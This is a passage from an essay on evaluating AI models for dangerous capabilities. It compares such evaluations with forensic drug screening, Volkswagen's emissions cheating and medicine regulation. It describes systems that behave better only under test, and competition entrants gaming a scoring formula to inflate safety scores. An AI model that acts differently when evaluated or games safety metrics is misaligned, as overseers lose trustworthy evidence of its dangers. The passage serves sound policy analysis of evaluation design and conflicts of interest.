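The forensic institute in Victoria, Australia, ran toxicology tests on 21,486 deaths in five years. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found public benchmark scores for only 188 models, before removing duplicates and models with few results. If one team spent the EU code's 20 working days on each case, it would need about 17 years for the models and almost 2,000 years for the deaths.

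Developers can therefore use methods that would be far too slow for a laboratory's routine work, such as weeks of open-ended testing. They can also tolerate a higher rate of false alarms. A laboratory that wrongly flagged 1% of its samples would have hundreds of extra cases to investigate, whereas a developer may have only a few models to examine in a year. Each investigation can still be expensive, though, and a delay may cost the developer a lot of money.

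Mistakes are also harder to learn from when there are few dangerous models to test. If a drug test misses 5% of dangerous samples, a laboratory that receives 1,000 of them will miss about 50. Each miss may harm somebody, but after the first few, staff have a chance to notice the pattern and fix the test. If a developer has one dangerous model and the same 5% chance of missing it, a single miss could affect thousands of people. Even after a long record without accidents, the developer would know little about how often its test misses dangerous models.

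When a drug screen misses a substance, the mistake usually concerns one person, but a dangerous capability that testing misses is in every copy of the model. Thousands of people could be using it within a few days of release, and some of the harm they do may be irreversible.

The difference in possible harm weakens the critic's case. Studying a model more deeply makes a developer less likely to miss a danger in it, but a miss rate that a drug laboratory can tolerate would be reckless for a model capable of mass harm. The developer's tests would have to be much better than the laboratory's just to keep the expected harm the same.

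### Car emissions and medicines

Other analogies fit some of these differences better. Gal compares AI evaluations to car emissions tests. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency found that Volkswagen cars switched to a cleaner mode under laboratory conditions. On the road they emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen wanted to pass the test and sell its cars, and the rules had not prevented it from making cars that ran cleaner only during the test.

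AI developers also make the product they are testing, and they benefit when it passes. Gal has seen a similar problem in a research competition on brain scans, where some entrants exploited a flaw in the scoring formula to raise their safety scores without making their systems safer. Gal recommends that the people who design a safety measure should not be the ones who try to break the system. The comparison with drug screening is less useful here, because the laboratory that screens for a drug did not make it.

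But regulators already had nitrogen oxides on their list and could measure them accurately. The test failed because Volkswagen cheated, so a longer list of pollutants would not have helped. The emissions case is therefore useful as a warning about conflicts of interest, but it offers little help with dangers that nobody has named.

Microsoft has looked to the regulation of medicines instead. In *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, a case study for the company, Benamouzig and Carpenter describe a system in which a new medicine must go through a minimum set of experiments, after which the state can refuse to allow its sale. Regulators weigh the medicine's benefits against its harms, both of which are unknown at the start.

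In several ways this is closer to AI than a urine screen is. The developer is known, there are relatively few products, and each can be studied for months. An AI model may also do a great deal of good, which would be lost if it were not released, and this is hardly a concern with an illegal opioid. Microsoft's *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing*, an overview of the wider project, treats the timing of tests as an open question, including which risks to examine before release and which afterwards.

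The analogy with medicines has limits too. A medicine has an intended use and a recommended dose, so researchers can test it on the kind of patient who will take it. People use the same AI model for anything from doing homework to hacking, and no trial could cover every use. The EU can restrict a model, but developers do not need its approval to release one. Benamouzig and Carpenter explain that companies pay for so many drug trials because they cannot earn money from a medicine without permission to sell it. Requiring permission to sell would have much less influence on a developer that gives its model away.
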